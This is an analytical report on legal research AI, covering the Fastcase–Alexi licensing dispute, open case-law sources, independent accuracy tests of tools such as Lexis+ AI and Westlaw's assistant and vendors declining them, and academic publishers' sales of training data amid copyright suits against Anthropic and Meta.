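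Alexi could delete the original case files in an afternoon, but no one has a reliable way to remove one supplier's contribution from a trained model, because training spreads each document's influence across many weights. Alexi would have to replace the model with one trained on cases from another source. It would also have to rebuild its search index, and it could lose many of its question-and-answer pairs, which an executive described as derived from case law.

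Alexi would keep some of its product but lose the parts that make it useful to a lawyer. Fastcase says an Alexi executive described the product as a layer on top of other companies' AI models, and Fastcase's claim does not cover those general models.

Judge Leon has not ruled on destruction, and a court could find a breach but award only damages. Alexi has already argued that money would be an adequate remedy, and it could support this by comparing Fastcase's losses with its own, which the judge viewed as economic. Fastcase responds that the parties acknowledged in the agreement that a breach would cause irreparable harm.

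The demand can do damage even if no court grants it, because investors in a company built on licensed data have to consider whether the supplier might one day claim the models as well as the feed. Paying for permanent rights at the start reduces that risk. Ross did this when it licensed the Casemaker archive in perpetuity.

The suit also gives developers another reason to say little about their training data. On 3 November 2025 Alexi's lawyers wrote to deny any breach, arguing that training on Fastcase's cases was exactly what Alexi had paid for. Three weeks later Fastcase quoted the letter in its complaint as an admission. Even so, good provenance records would let a developer find and remove one supplier's documents before retraining.

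Alexi was among the few legal research companies that let the testing firm Vals AI publish their scores. Alexi had daily updates when it earned its score, so the score is a poor guide to how the product would perform without them.

*Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Proskauer, treats the suit as a test of whether broad licence terms such as "competitive use" cover generative AI. If Fastcase wins, data owners whose old contracts have similar wording will be in a strong position against customers who have since added AI. If Alexi wins, data owners will probably write explicit AI bans into new contracts, so the ruling would help existing customers more than new start-ups.

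### Building on open case law

Both companies have a reason to describe Fastcase's archive as nearly irreplaceable. Fastcase needs to show the archive's value for its trade secret claim, and estimates that digitising US case law alone would cost $5 million to $10 million, not counting the work of organising it. Alexi says in its antitrust claim that recreating the archive could take decades.

Harvard Law School's library has already done much of the digitising. Its Caselaw Access Project scanned about 40 million pages of printed court reports, containing some 6.7 million decisions from colonial times to about 2020. Ravel Law, a start-up that LexisNexis later bought, funded the project, and the funding came with commercial restrictions. Until 2024 most users could download only 500 cases a day. Anyone can now download the whole collection and use it commercially, but it omits most decisions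 that courts did not select for official publication, and it is not updated daily.

CourtListener, a free database run by the non-profit Free Law Project, helps developers stay current by collecting new opinions from court websites. It also includes Harvard's cases. Developers can download its more than nine million decisions in bulk or retrieve them through an API. Its coverage depends on what courts put online. Federal law requires federal courts to post their written opinions, but many state trial courts post few or none.

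Developers can also start from training sets that others have screened for legal risk. The Common Pile, released in 2025, contains about eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text, including court decisions from both collections. The KL3M Data Project, released the same year, contains more than 132 million documents from sources that its creators had checked for copyright and contract restrictions. A model can learn how legal writing works from either one, but developers would still need a daily feed of court decisions.

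A new firm could therefore build a current research tool for published appellate decisions without licensing data from Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis or Clio. Matching their coverage would be much harder, because the firm would lack many older unpublished decisions and state trial rulings and would have to collect statutes and regulations separately.

It would also need a citator, a service like KeyCite. CourtListener's links between decisions show that one cites another, but not whether the later court agreed. Software may now be able to do more of the reading needed to tell. Ambrogi (2026), in *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite*, reports that the legal software company Filevine launched an AI citator in September 2026, and that its chief executive says the citator performs at least as well as those of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. That is a vendor's claim about its own product, and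 the worst error a citator can make is to call an overruled case good law.

An auditor needs less case law than a competitor does. The open collections are enough to check citations to most published cases, but they are less useful for finding cases a tool left out. If a commercial product misses an unpublished ruling that only the large databases hold, an auditor working from open sources will probably miss it too.

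## Independent tests of legal research tools, and the vendors that declined them

Lawyers choosing a research tool have mostly had to rely on the seller's claims. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its Lexis+ AI assistant, and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero" in Westlaw's tool. Researchers at Stanford and Yale checked such claims in 2024. The testing firm Vals AI ran a comparison in 2025 after asking each vendor's permission, and neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters, the two dominant companies, appears in its results.

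### The Stanford and Yale study

Magesh and colleagues deposited their 202 questions in a public registry on 22 March 2024, before testing the tools. This step, called preregistration, stops researchers from keeping only the questions that a product gets wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam practice material. Another 70 concerned law that varies between courts or had recently changed, 30 concerned simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 had a false premise. One of these 22 asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels.

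The team put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, Ask Practical Law AI and, for comparison, GPT-4 without a legal database. They graded the answers by hand for correctness, meaning that the answer is true and relevant, and for groundedness, meaning that the cited sources support it. They illustrate what counts as a hallucination with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

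| Answer | Grade | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing Obergefell v. Hodges, the case that established the right | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing Miranda v. Arizona, a case about police questioning | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucination |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| There is no such right | Incorrect | Hallucination |
| The tool declines to answer | Refusal | Incomplete |

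Under the grading scheme, a partial answer counts as correct, but a single false statement makes the whole answer incorrect. To check the grading, a fourth person graded 48 answers without seeing the original grades and agreed with 85.4% of them.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

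All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, so retrieval from a legal database helped. With 202 questions, chance can move a hallucination rate by five to seven points either way, which is too little to explain the gap between Lexis+ AI and the Westlaw tool. Part of the gap may come from answer length. The Westlaw tool's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, and longer answers have more room for errors. If errors were spread evenly over the words, Lexis+ AI's rate would rise from 17% to about 26% at 350 words, which would account for roughly half the gap.

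The causes of the errors matter more for who can build a reliable tool. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of the Westlaw tool's. Faulty reasoning was the main cause of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations, at 61%. The tool often found suitable documents but misread them. One answer gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in the case it named. Another described the Nebraska Supreme Court as reversing the US Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which no state court can do. A larger or better-edited corpus would not have prevented these errors.

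Westlaw's annotations may even have hidden some mistakes. The tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out any case with a KeyCite red flag. If so, the lawyer gets the bad rule without the warning.

### Three refusals

The first version of the study had no results for Westlaw's main AI tool, because Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access. The researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI instead, and found it accurate on 18% of the questions. Critics objected that this was the wrong product. LawSites reported that Greg Lambert, who manages knowledge services at a law firm, had asked the Westlaw tool one of the study's example questions, which Ask Practical Law AI had failed, and got the right answer. Thomson Reuters said that Ask Practical Law AI was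 not intended for researching cases and statutes.

The criticism was fair, but Thomson Reuters had caused the problem by refusing access to the Westlaw tool. It granted access once the study was public. The team ran the questions on the tool between 23 and 27 May 2024, and *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), added the results on 30 May. The Westlaw tool was more than twice as accurate as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

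LexisNexis used the study as advertising. Its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), dated 1 June, claims accurate answers at "more than three times" the rate of Thomson Reuters' product, meaning Ask Practical Law AI. The rate was about one and a half times that of Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool, whose results had come out two days earlier.

### What the vendors' conditions did to the study

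Several of the limitations that Magesh and colleagues list in their seventh section come from the vendors' conditions of use. LexisNexis's terms forbid automated access, so someone had to paste each question into a chat window. This falls far short of the automated access with generous limits that Brundage and colleagues set as an auditor's minimum. Pasting questions and grading answers by hand kept the study to 202 questions.

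The tools, especially Lexis+ AI, also changed while the team was testing them. An outsider can't tell whether a change comes from the legal company's engineers or from a new version of the underlying general model. The tools list the documents they retrieve but don't show which passages the language model received, so when an answer is wrong, a tester often can't tell whether the software left out the key passage or the model failed to use it.

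The study's most serious limit is that the team deliberately picked hard questions. It states that its figures do not estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use, and only the vendors know what customers ask.

Mike Dahn, head of product management for Westlaw, replied to the study in a post published by Thomson Reuters. He said the study included question types that the company rarely or never sees. He wrote that the company's internal tests showed about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions customers ask. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior one settled disagreements. Dahn also offered to help set up a consortium to maintain shared tests.

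Figures of 90% and 42% can both be correct if the questions and definitions differ enough. Readers can inspect the Stanford questions, answers and grades for the half of the data that the team released, but Thomson Reuters has not published its own. A random sample of real customer questions, with clients' details removed and the grades attached, would do much to explain the gap, and only the company can supply it.

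LexisNexis objected on other grounds. Jeffrey Pfeifer, its chief product officer, told LawSites that the researchers had never contacted the company and had used a broader definition of hallucination than its own, and that an upgrade in late April 2024 had fixed many of the problems. He said the promise of hallucination-free citations applies to linked citations, which a user can click and read. A link shows only that the cited case exists. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for a stricter test than Stanford's, in which a source must support the claim for the particular court, date and stage of the case.

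### The Vals AI report

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), published that October, covers three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, along with ChatGPT and a group of human lawyers. Vals AI ran it as follows:

1. Large law firms, including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss, wrote 200 questions on US law and supplied model answers with the sources they expected.
2. In July 2025 Vals AI sent each question to each product at least three times, without follow-up questions.
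3. A US law firm provided lawyers with research experience, who answered the same questions within two weeks. They could use any research tool except generative AI.
4. Vals AI removed details that would identify who had written an answer. At least two lawyers or law librarians then scored each one, and a third checked any score of zero.
5. Accuracy made up 50% of the final score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity 10%.

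The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the products scored between 79% and 81%, and the lawyers scored 71%.

A careful lawyer could probably score higher than these lawyers did. They averaged about 23 minutes a question and tended to write short answers, which lost marks when they left out part of the model answer. They scored 18% on whether the Federal Trade Commission has power over non-profit organisations, because they gave the basic rule and little about its exceptions, while the AI products scored 80% to 100%. The lawyers did better where a question depended on knowing the trade. They scored 100% on a question about the sale of an investment through an unlicensed "broker", which some of the AI products mistook for a question about real estate.

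Unlike the Stanford team, Vals AI could submit nearly all its questions by software, because the vendors cooperated. But it found a mistake in one question after the vendors had withdrawn its access, so it could not run a corrected version and dropped the question. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer. Blind grading reduces the risk that this affected the scores, but has no effect on which companies took part.

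### Who stayed out

Vals AI evaluates a product only if the vendor explicitly agrees, and the vendor can withdraw before publication. It invited the most widely used legal research companies to take part. According to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in and gave no reason. vLex, which owned Fastcase and was due to become part of Clio, agreed to enter its Vincent AI assistant but later withdrew. Its spokesperson said the test was not designed for enterprise AI tools.

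vLex's reply has some merit, since Vals AI asked single questions and did not use the products' built-in workflows. But Vincent AI had taken part in an earlier Vals AI study, published in February 2025, which tested other legal tasks. Some vendors had signed up for legal research in that first study but dropped out when Vals AI moved legal research to a separate report, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

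At least two withdrawals came after testing had begun. Vals AI evaluated Lexis+ AI for the February report before LexisNexis withdrew it from the published sections, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). At least one big vendor took part in the October report but then did not want its results shown, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025).

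### How consent can distort the average

A rule like this can mislead readers even if every published score is right. Suppose six companies sell legal research tools, and a fair test gives them accuracy scores of 84, 80, 76, 68, 62 and 56, an average of 71. Suppose lawyers also score 71 on the same test.

Each company learns its score and withdraws if it did worse than the lawyers. Three products remain, with an average score of 80%. A reviewer could truthfully write that every published product beat the lawyers, by nine points on average, although the six tools together only matched them. If the three companies that withdrew have 80% of the customers, the average accuracy across all customers is about 66%, compared with 71% for the lawyers.

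Withdrawals can raise the published average even when all the tools are equally good. If five tools would each get 75% of all possible questions right, luck might still give them scores of 70%, 73%, 75%, 77% and 80% on a 200-question test. If the vendors of the two lowest-scoring tools withdraw, the published average is just over 77%, and the vendor of the top-scoring tool can advertise a lead that would probably disappear in a second test.

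The bias can also make the technology look worse than it is. In the first example, the published average would be 62 if the three best tools belonged to large companies that declined because they saw nothing to gain from a comparison. Artificial Lawyer suggests this might happen because a famous brand has more to lose than a start-up, even from finishing one point behind. It also reports complaints that results are out of date after three months, but points out that this applies equally to the companies that took part.

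The absence of Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis does not prove that their tools would have done badly. In many markets, good sellers would take a test because buyers would assume the worst about any seller that refused. That pressure is weak here because law firms already pay Westlaw or Lexis for the case law, and many will use the assistant that comes with the database whether or not it has a published score. Control of the corpus therefore makes it less risky to refuse the test. A small company gains more from a good result, and Alexi advertised its result with the remark that many others "chose not to be tested".

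Vals AI could remove part of the bias by letting vendors decline before the test but not after it, or by naming everyone who withdrew. Companies that expect a poor score would still stay away. Researchers can instead test products without permission, as ordinary subscribers, which is how Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI. But a vendor can restrict sales to law firms, as Thomson Reuters did with its Westlaw tool, and Stanford HAI notes that many start-ups restrict access even more. Rich customers can run private tests, but the law firm Paul Weiss spent nearly a year and a half testing one product without developing what it called "hard metrics".

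### What the databases added

ChatGPT scored 80% on accuracy, matching the average of the three specialist products, and outperformed them on five types of question. The specialists led on source quality, by 76% to 70%. Source quality makes up 40% of the overall score, so this lead adds 2.4 points. Vals AI concludes that access to proprietary databases sets a product apart, even when their contents are mostly public.

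The evidence for that conclusion is thin, because the owners of the three largest legal databases were missing from the results. Counsel Stack, which LawSites describes as an open-source legal knowledge platform, got the highest score on every criterion. Its lead may come less from exclusive data than from where the products search. Specialist products often search only their own legal collections, while ChatGPT searched the open web and sometimes relied on an article about a law without citing the law itself. Asked how many states require hospitals to use a standard application form for financial help, ChatGPT correctly named two states but cited only an article.

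A general AI company could fix much of this by telling its model to look for official sources first. Tara Waters, a consultant who worked with Vals AI on the study, told Artificial Lawyer that it seemed "potentially an easy fix". Rayan Krishnan of Vals AI also expected the gap to narrow. ChatGPT already beat the specialists on sources for questions that needed the latest information, because the web updates faster than many databases. A closed corpus should help more with material that is not on the web, such as unpublished decisions, but questions that law firms could answer with links to public sources do little to test that advantage.

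### Retests in 2026

LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns against applying the 2024 scores to products that the companies have since replaced. *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) still cites the range of 17% to 33% because there is no newer figure of the same kind. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 202 questions on the current products. The Stanford team kept half its questions out of the public data so that developers could not train on them, but LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters received all of them when the team entered them into the companies' tools.

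The closest thing to a retest, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), covers a different task. It uses 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law, such as whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from a person's unemployment benefit. The answer key comes from tables that lawyers at the US Department of Labor compile by hand over six months. Westlaw's tool for comparing states got 58% right and Lexis+ AI 64%, compared with 50% for answering "yes" every time.

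The Westlaw tool found 91% of the laws in the key but also reported 596 that the key did not contain, often because it mistook a related provision for the one in question. Lexis+ AI, by contrast, reported only 97 laws outside the key but found just 29% of those in it. Westlaw's interface limited questions to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanation that the other systems received. This may account for some of Westlaw's low score.

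STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers had helped to build, scored 83%. When they checked its apparent errors by hand, they found 135 laws that the Department of Labor had missed, which raised the score to 92%. They did not fully recheck the commercial tools, so the comparison favours STARA. But the omissions they found amount to about 8% of the questions, so correcting for them could raise the score of Westlaw's tool to about 66% at most.

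STARA, a university team's tool that worked from the public text of state statutes, did better on this task than the two largest publishers did with their own databases. Its advantage came from careful handling of definitions and cross-references, and from far more computing time. It used on the order of days for the whole test, while the commercial tools promise a survey in minutes.

Court cases show that errors continue, but not how often, because nobody counts the filings in which a tool made no mistake. In April 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit criticised a lawyer over a brief that staff had prepared with CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' assistant. The brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. In October another federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking points from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. *Commit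 or Abstain?* cites a public tracker that had recorded 2,203 matters in which AI hallucinations reached a court, 1,264 of them in 2026. Afane and colleagues say that most of the cases reported when they wrote came from consumer chatbots.

General models are much easier to compare. Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) ranks 149 of them on a public set of legal reasoning tasks, with a top score of 88.56% in October. Most LegalBench tasks supply the text to analyse, so a high score does not show that a model can find the right case. Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* (2026), which uses 262 expert-written questions, had a top score of 75.44%. A law firm can look up how dozens of general models did on these tests, but it has no comparable ranking that includes the Westlaw and Lexis assistants.

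Thomson Reuters has continued to run its own tests, and in July 2026 it described an evaluation in which other AI models score the answers of research systems connected to Westlaw (Thomson Reuters, 2026). Its experts wrote the lists of points a complete answer needs, and the company calibrated the scoring against expert grades. To measure factual accuracy, the system extracts each claim and checks whether the cited source supports it. This would catch a citation to Miranda in an answer about marriage, but it could miss that a later court has overturned a rule, because the old case still supports the claim. In September the company added that outside legal and AI academics had also tested its Thomson model, and that early evaluations put it on a par with the leading general models (Thomson Reuters, 2026). The company chose those testers, so the result has the same weakness as a score that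 a vendor could have withdrawn.

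## Scholarly publishers as sellers of training data

Several academic publishers sell their text to AI developers, whereas Thomson Reuters keeps Westlaw's headnotes for its own products. John Wiley & Sons, a US publisher of scientific journals and textbooks, had earned more than $110 million from AI by April 2026, according to its annual results, *Research and AI Momentum, Record Margins and Cash Flow Growth* (2026). A publisher that sells data has a reason to supply many developers. Whether small developers and independent testers benefit depends on the price and on what the contracts let them see.

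### How publishers got the rights

Researchers write journal articles, usually on a university salary and often with a public grant, and other researchers review them, mostly without pay. US law gives the author the copyright and requires a signed document to transfer it, so journals ask authors to sign one before publication. For decades the usual form gave the publisher the whole copyright, or an exclusive licence that had much the same effect. Some journals belong to scientific societies, which hire a publisher to run them.

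University libraries mostly rent access to scholarly articles, under contracts that say who may read them and how. These contracts typically ban systematic downloading, so a student may read fifty papers about a protein but may not use a program to download fifty thousand.

Publishers can limit text and data mining, the use of software to find facts or patterns in large numbers of documents. When Elsevier opened its journals to mining by subscribers in 2014, it set a provisional limit of 10,000 articles a week, according to Van Noorden's *Elsevier opens its papers to text-mining* in Nature. At that rate, a researcher would need almost two years to collect a million articles. Researchers could publish their results only for non-commercial use and could quote at most 200 characters from an article. Elsevier now bans AI training in addition to limits like these. Since 2014, British law has let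 people with lawful access mine articles for non-commercial research, whatever their contract says, but that doesn't help a company building a product.

Anyone can read open-access articles, but developers may not be allowed to train on all of them. The most permissive common licence, CC BY, lets anyone copy and adapt an article for any purpose, including commercial use, if they credit the author. Other licences forbid commercial use or sharing adapted versions, and some free articles carry no open licence at all. Lawyers still disagree about how a model trained on millions of articles could credit their authors. Developers can avoid most of these questions by paying a publisher. For most older articles, and in fields such as chemistry where open access spread slowly, they have to pay a publisher or rely on fair use.

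### Wiley's sales and its customers

Wiley's financial year ends on 30 April. Hershberger (2026), in *Wiley Expects AI Sales to Multiply*, gives these figures for its AI revenue:

| Financial year | AI revenue | Recurring part |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $23 million | not given |
| 2025 | about $40 million | $1 million |
| 2026 | $49 million | $8 million |
| 2027 (Wiley's forecast) | over $50 million | $16 million to $24 million |

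AI brought in about 3% of Wiley's $1.68 billion revenue in fiscal 2026. Sales are uneven because a few large deals account for much of the total. Publishers Weekly's *Wiley Reports Big Jump in Profits in Fiscal 2025* mentions a single $18 million agreement with a technology company. Publishers Weekly's *Wiley Touts AI Strengths in First Quarter Report* (2025) reports that Wiley made $29 million from AI licences in the three months to July 2025, which was more than half of its AI revenue for fiscal 2026. The same quarter a year later brought in $14 million. Hershberger (2026), in *Fewer AI Licenses Drive Wiley to a Soft Quarter*, reports that operating income fell from $31 million to $2.9 million, although restructuring and the cost of buying another publisher also contributed.

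Wiley's chief executive, Matthew Kissner, told investors in June 2026 that four developers of large language models buy training text from the company and that most have bought more than once (*Q4 2026 John Wiley & Sons Inc Earnings Call*). If they accounted for all $41 million of the year's non-recurring revenue, they paid about $10 million each on average.

Another 19 companies subscribe to what Wiley calls knowledge feeds, which supply articles to the customer's own AI tools. Twelve work in life sciences, four in engineering, materials or chemistry, two in finance and one in agriculture and food. They include seven of the ten largest drug companies. A typical contract costs six figures a year and covers one content collection for one department. By September, Wiley had 23 subscribers. Wiley also licenses material to OpenEvidence, a medical answer service.

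Wiley also sells other publishers' work through a service called Nexus, which brought in $19 million in fiscal 2026. Nexus had 41 partners in June and 71 by September. A small scientific society could hardly negotiate with a company the size of Microsoft, so Nexus may bring it income it would not otherwise get. Developers also avoid negotiating dozens of separate contracts. But the arrangement gives Wiley a say in the price and terms of articles it doesn't publish. In the summer of 2026, Wiley also bought Emerald Publishing for about $450 million, which brought Wiley's own list to roughly 2,500 journals. Kissner cited the value of Emerald's content for AI as one reason for the purchase.

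### Selling once, selling continuously and not selling

With a training licence, the publisher typically delivers a set of files for the developer to train a model on, then has to find another deal the next year. A retrieval licence works like a subscription, because the publisher keeps sending new articles for the customer's system to search. Craig Albright, Wiley's finance chief, told investors that the company was shifting from non-recurring training sales towards recurring revenue (Benzinga's *John Wiley & Sons Q4 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*). In the quarter to July 2026, training still accounted for $10.5 million of the $14 million.

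The shift would also give Wiley more power over its customers, since a company that depends on a feed would be in Alexi's position if its relationship with Wiley broke down.

Taylor & Francis, a British publisher owned by Informa, has mostly made one-off sales. In 2024 it signed a $10 million deal that gave Microsoft access to part of its library for training, and Informa sold $75 million of non-recurring data access that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Academic Publishers Sign AI Deals as US Cuts Research Grants* (2025). The following year Taylor & Francis grew by 4% excluding such contracts but shrank by 2% including them. Open Library of Humanities' *Infrastructure Landlords* (2026), an anonymous critic's reading of the publishers' calls with investors, also quotes Informa's managers as saying that they were in no rush to accept poor terms and had not yet monetised journals in this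 way. The early sales were therefore probably mostly of books.

RELX, which owns both Elsevier and LexisNexis, told investors that broad licensing of its core data was not part of its strategy. It prefers to build AI tools on that material itself, as Elsevier did with Scopus AI. RELX is under little financial pressure to license. Its scientific and medical division made an adjusted operating profit of about £1 billion on revenue of £2.7 billion in 2025, so a $10 million licence would add less than 1% to the division's profit. A developer who buys from Wiley, Taylor & Francis and every Nexus partner would still lack the subscription articles of Elsevier, one of the largest journal publishers.

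### Who can afford a $10 million licence

Suppose a start-up and a large AI company each pay $10 million, the price of the Microsoft deal, for the same training licence. The start-up sells a specialist research tool for $2,000 a year, and the large company sells a general assistant for $20 a month.

| | Start-up | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Licence cost per customer | $10,000 | $10 |
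| Revenue per year | $2 million | $240 million |
| Time for revenue to match the licence fee | 5 years | about 15 days |

If the product needs text from five publishers at that price, the text would cost the start-up 25 years of revenue and the large company about eleven weeks. The start-up's customers might value the scientific text far more than the general assistant's users do, but they are too few to share the cost.

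A publisher could charge the start-up less. Supplying a second copy of the files costs almost nothing, so even $100,000 would be nearly all profit. But negotiating each contract takes staff time, and the publisher may worry that a cheap deal will lower the price it can ask of Microsoft. If it plans to sell its own research assistant, it also has a reason not to supply a competitor.

A feed is easier to afford. At $300,000 a year, it would cost the start-up $300 per customer, or 15% of its revenue. But Wiley's six-figure contracts cover only one department's use, and a start-up that sells answers to the public would probably need wider rights and pay more for them.

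### Bartz v. Anthropic and the price of not asking

The best-known price for AI training data comes from a settlement over unlicensed copies. In 2024 the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries, including Library Genesis. It had also bought printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages.

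In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Anthropic's models was fair use because it was highly transformative, and that scanning books the company had bought was also fair use. Downloading pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not fair use, since Anthropic "could have purchased or otherwise accessed lawfully" the same books, as quoted in JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). The piracy claim was heading for trial when the two sides settled for $1.5 billion.

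Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved Anthropic's class action settlement on 20 July 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) covers 482,460 books, at about $3,100 each before lawyers' fees and costs. US law sets damages of at least $750 per work for ordinary infringement and up to $150,000 if it was wilful, so Anthropic could have owed between about $360 million and $72 billion for these books if it had lost at trial.

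In the settlement, the authors gave up claims over past copying for training, but they did not grant Anthropic a licence. They kept any claims over what Claude writes and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. The settlement amount also doesn't measure what training on a book is worth. At an assumed $30 each, one copy of every book would have cost about $14.5 million, or 1% of the settlement, and on Judge Alsup's reasoning Anthropic could then have scanned the books and trained on them.

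A developer can buy a second-hand textbook cheaply without signing anything, but getting a recent subscription article usually means accepting the publisher's terms, which may forbid training even where copyright law would allow it. If other courts follow Judge Alsup, journal publishers' contracts will matter more than their copyrights.

The settlement also did almost nothing for journals directly. To qualify, a work needed an ISBN or an ASIN (Amazon's product number) and a timely US copyright registration, which individual articles rarely have. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes that the deal set no precedent. Judge Alsup's ruling stands but does not bind other judges.

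### Elsevier and others sue Meta

A newer case involves journal articles. On 5 May 2026 Elsevier, Cengage, Hachette, Macmillan, McGraw Hill and the novelist Scott Turow sued Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in a federal court in New York. In their press release, *Publishers and Authors File Class Action Lawsuit Against Meta and Zuckerberg* (2026), they call it the first AI suit by major publishing houses. They allege that Meta took millions of books and articles from pirate sites, as well as subscriber-only web pages, to train its Llama models. Holland & Knight (2026) lists a second claim, about copyright management information such as the author's name and the copyright notice. Meta has promised to fight the suit (Fortune, 2026).

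The publishers want Meta to pay damages and destroy all infringing copies. The second demand, like Fastcase's against Alexi, raises the question of whether a trained model counts as a copy.

The plaintiffs also argue that Meta damaged a real market for licences. Wiley's sales and a report by the UK Publishers Association support this argument. According to STM's *UK Publishers Association publishes comprehensive account of AI content licensing*, publishers have licensed text for mining for over a decade and were making AI training deals by 2023. Wiley isn't a plaintiff, but Albright told investors that the company was watching copyright cases that it expected to confirm the value of its content. The Third Circuit's ruling against Ross was the kind of decision he was hoping for, because it accepted that a licensing market was developing.

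Elsevier is an awkward plaintiff for the licence argument, because its parent company has told investors that it does not want to license its core data broadly. Meta can ask what sale Elsevier lost. Elsevier can reply that an owner may choose not to sell, and that the other plaintiffs do want to sell. The publishers also claim that Llama's output competes with their books, and cite a user who boasted of generating a 100-chapter novel from one prompt. This claim may matter more than the licence argument. In June 2025 another California judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta against a group of authors largely because they had brought too little evidence of market harm, and he suggested that better evidence could win.

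### Does licensed text make a better model?

Kissner argued to investors in September that reliability starts with the training material. "You have to fix what it learns from," he said (*Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026)). He didn't cite an experiment, and published experiments only partly support his claim.

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, came closest to testing the claim. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on web text with and without sites that had opted out of AI crawling. Leaving those sites out made almost no difference to general knowledge, but excluding the major publishers made the models worse at biomedicine. This is evidence that publishers' text has value in an expert field. But the models were very small by current standards, and web crawlers mostly collect what publishers show to non-subscribers, so the result is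 weak evidence about articles behind a paywall.

Developers can build models with good general ability without buying text from publishers. Models with 7 billion parameters trained on the Common Pile, the openly licensed collection of text described earlier, performed about as well as Meta's first two generations of Llama at the same size.

Articles contain useful material that their abstracts leave out. Westergaard and colleagues (2018) used software to search 15 million articles for relationships such as links between genes and diseases, and got better results from the full text than from abstracts alone. But they did not use a language model or compare paywalled articles with open ones.

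None of these studies measures what a licence adds for a developer who already has every abstract and every open-access paper. Measuring this would require training the same model with and without the licensed articles, then testing both versions on findings that appear only in the paywalled text. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Developers could run it, and the repeat purchases suggest that some of them find the licensed articles useful, although they may also be paying to avoid a lawsuit.

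### Corrections, retractions and payment

Publishers can also correct the record. When a journal retracts an article, withdrawing its findings because of error or fraud, a company with a continuing feed can remove the article from its search index the same day. A retraction changes nothing in a trained model until the developer retrains it, so the quality argument is much weaker for training licences, which are the larger part of Wiley's AI business.

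Peer review also lets bad work through. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Wiley had retracted more than 11,000 papers from Hindawi, a journal publisher it bought in 2021. Many came from paper mills, businesses that sell fake research to people who need publications. Wiley did find and withdraw these papers, and nobody does that for the web at large. But a developer who licensed them before the retractions would have paid for the kind of text that licensing is supposed to keep out.

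The publishers' strongest argument is that editing, checking and archiving cost money, and libraries may stop subscribing if AI answers replace visits to journals. Licence fees would replace some of that lost income, but writers do not always receive a share. Under the Anthropic settlement, authors and publishers share the payment for each book, either by a default split or according to their contract. Journal authors who signed over their copyright usually have no such claim. Some Taylor & Francis authors complained in 2024 that the company had not consulted them about the Microsoft deal.

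Open Library of Humanities, a charity that runs open-access journals and so has a stake in the argument, published the most thorough version of the critics' case. Its anonymous author compares the large publishers to landlords and argues that libraries depend on them because each article appears in only one place, so a library can't replace one journal with a cheaper one. Publishers are using that dependence to sell search tools, research metrics and AI. In the author's view, open access does not end the dependence, since a paper can be free to read while a few companies own the systems that researchers use to find and assess it.

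The landlord comparison fits RELX better than Wiley. Wiley lets customers, including AI companies that could become its competitors, build on its articles. But it is developing a research assistant for corporate laboratories, and if that succeeds, it will have less reason to supply rival products.

### What an outside researcher can inspect

A licence should make provenance easier to establish, because the publisher knows which articles it delivered, in which version and on what date. An auditor could use that record to remove leaked test questions.

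Only the publisher and the developer have the list of articles covered by a deal. Wiley has told investors how many developers buy training data and how much revenue they bring in, but not which articles each one received. Neither side has an obvious reason to disclose more, because doing so would show the developer's rivals part of its training mix and might weaken the publisher's position in its next negotiation.

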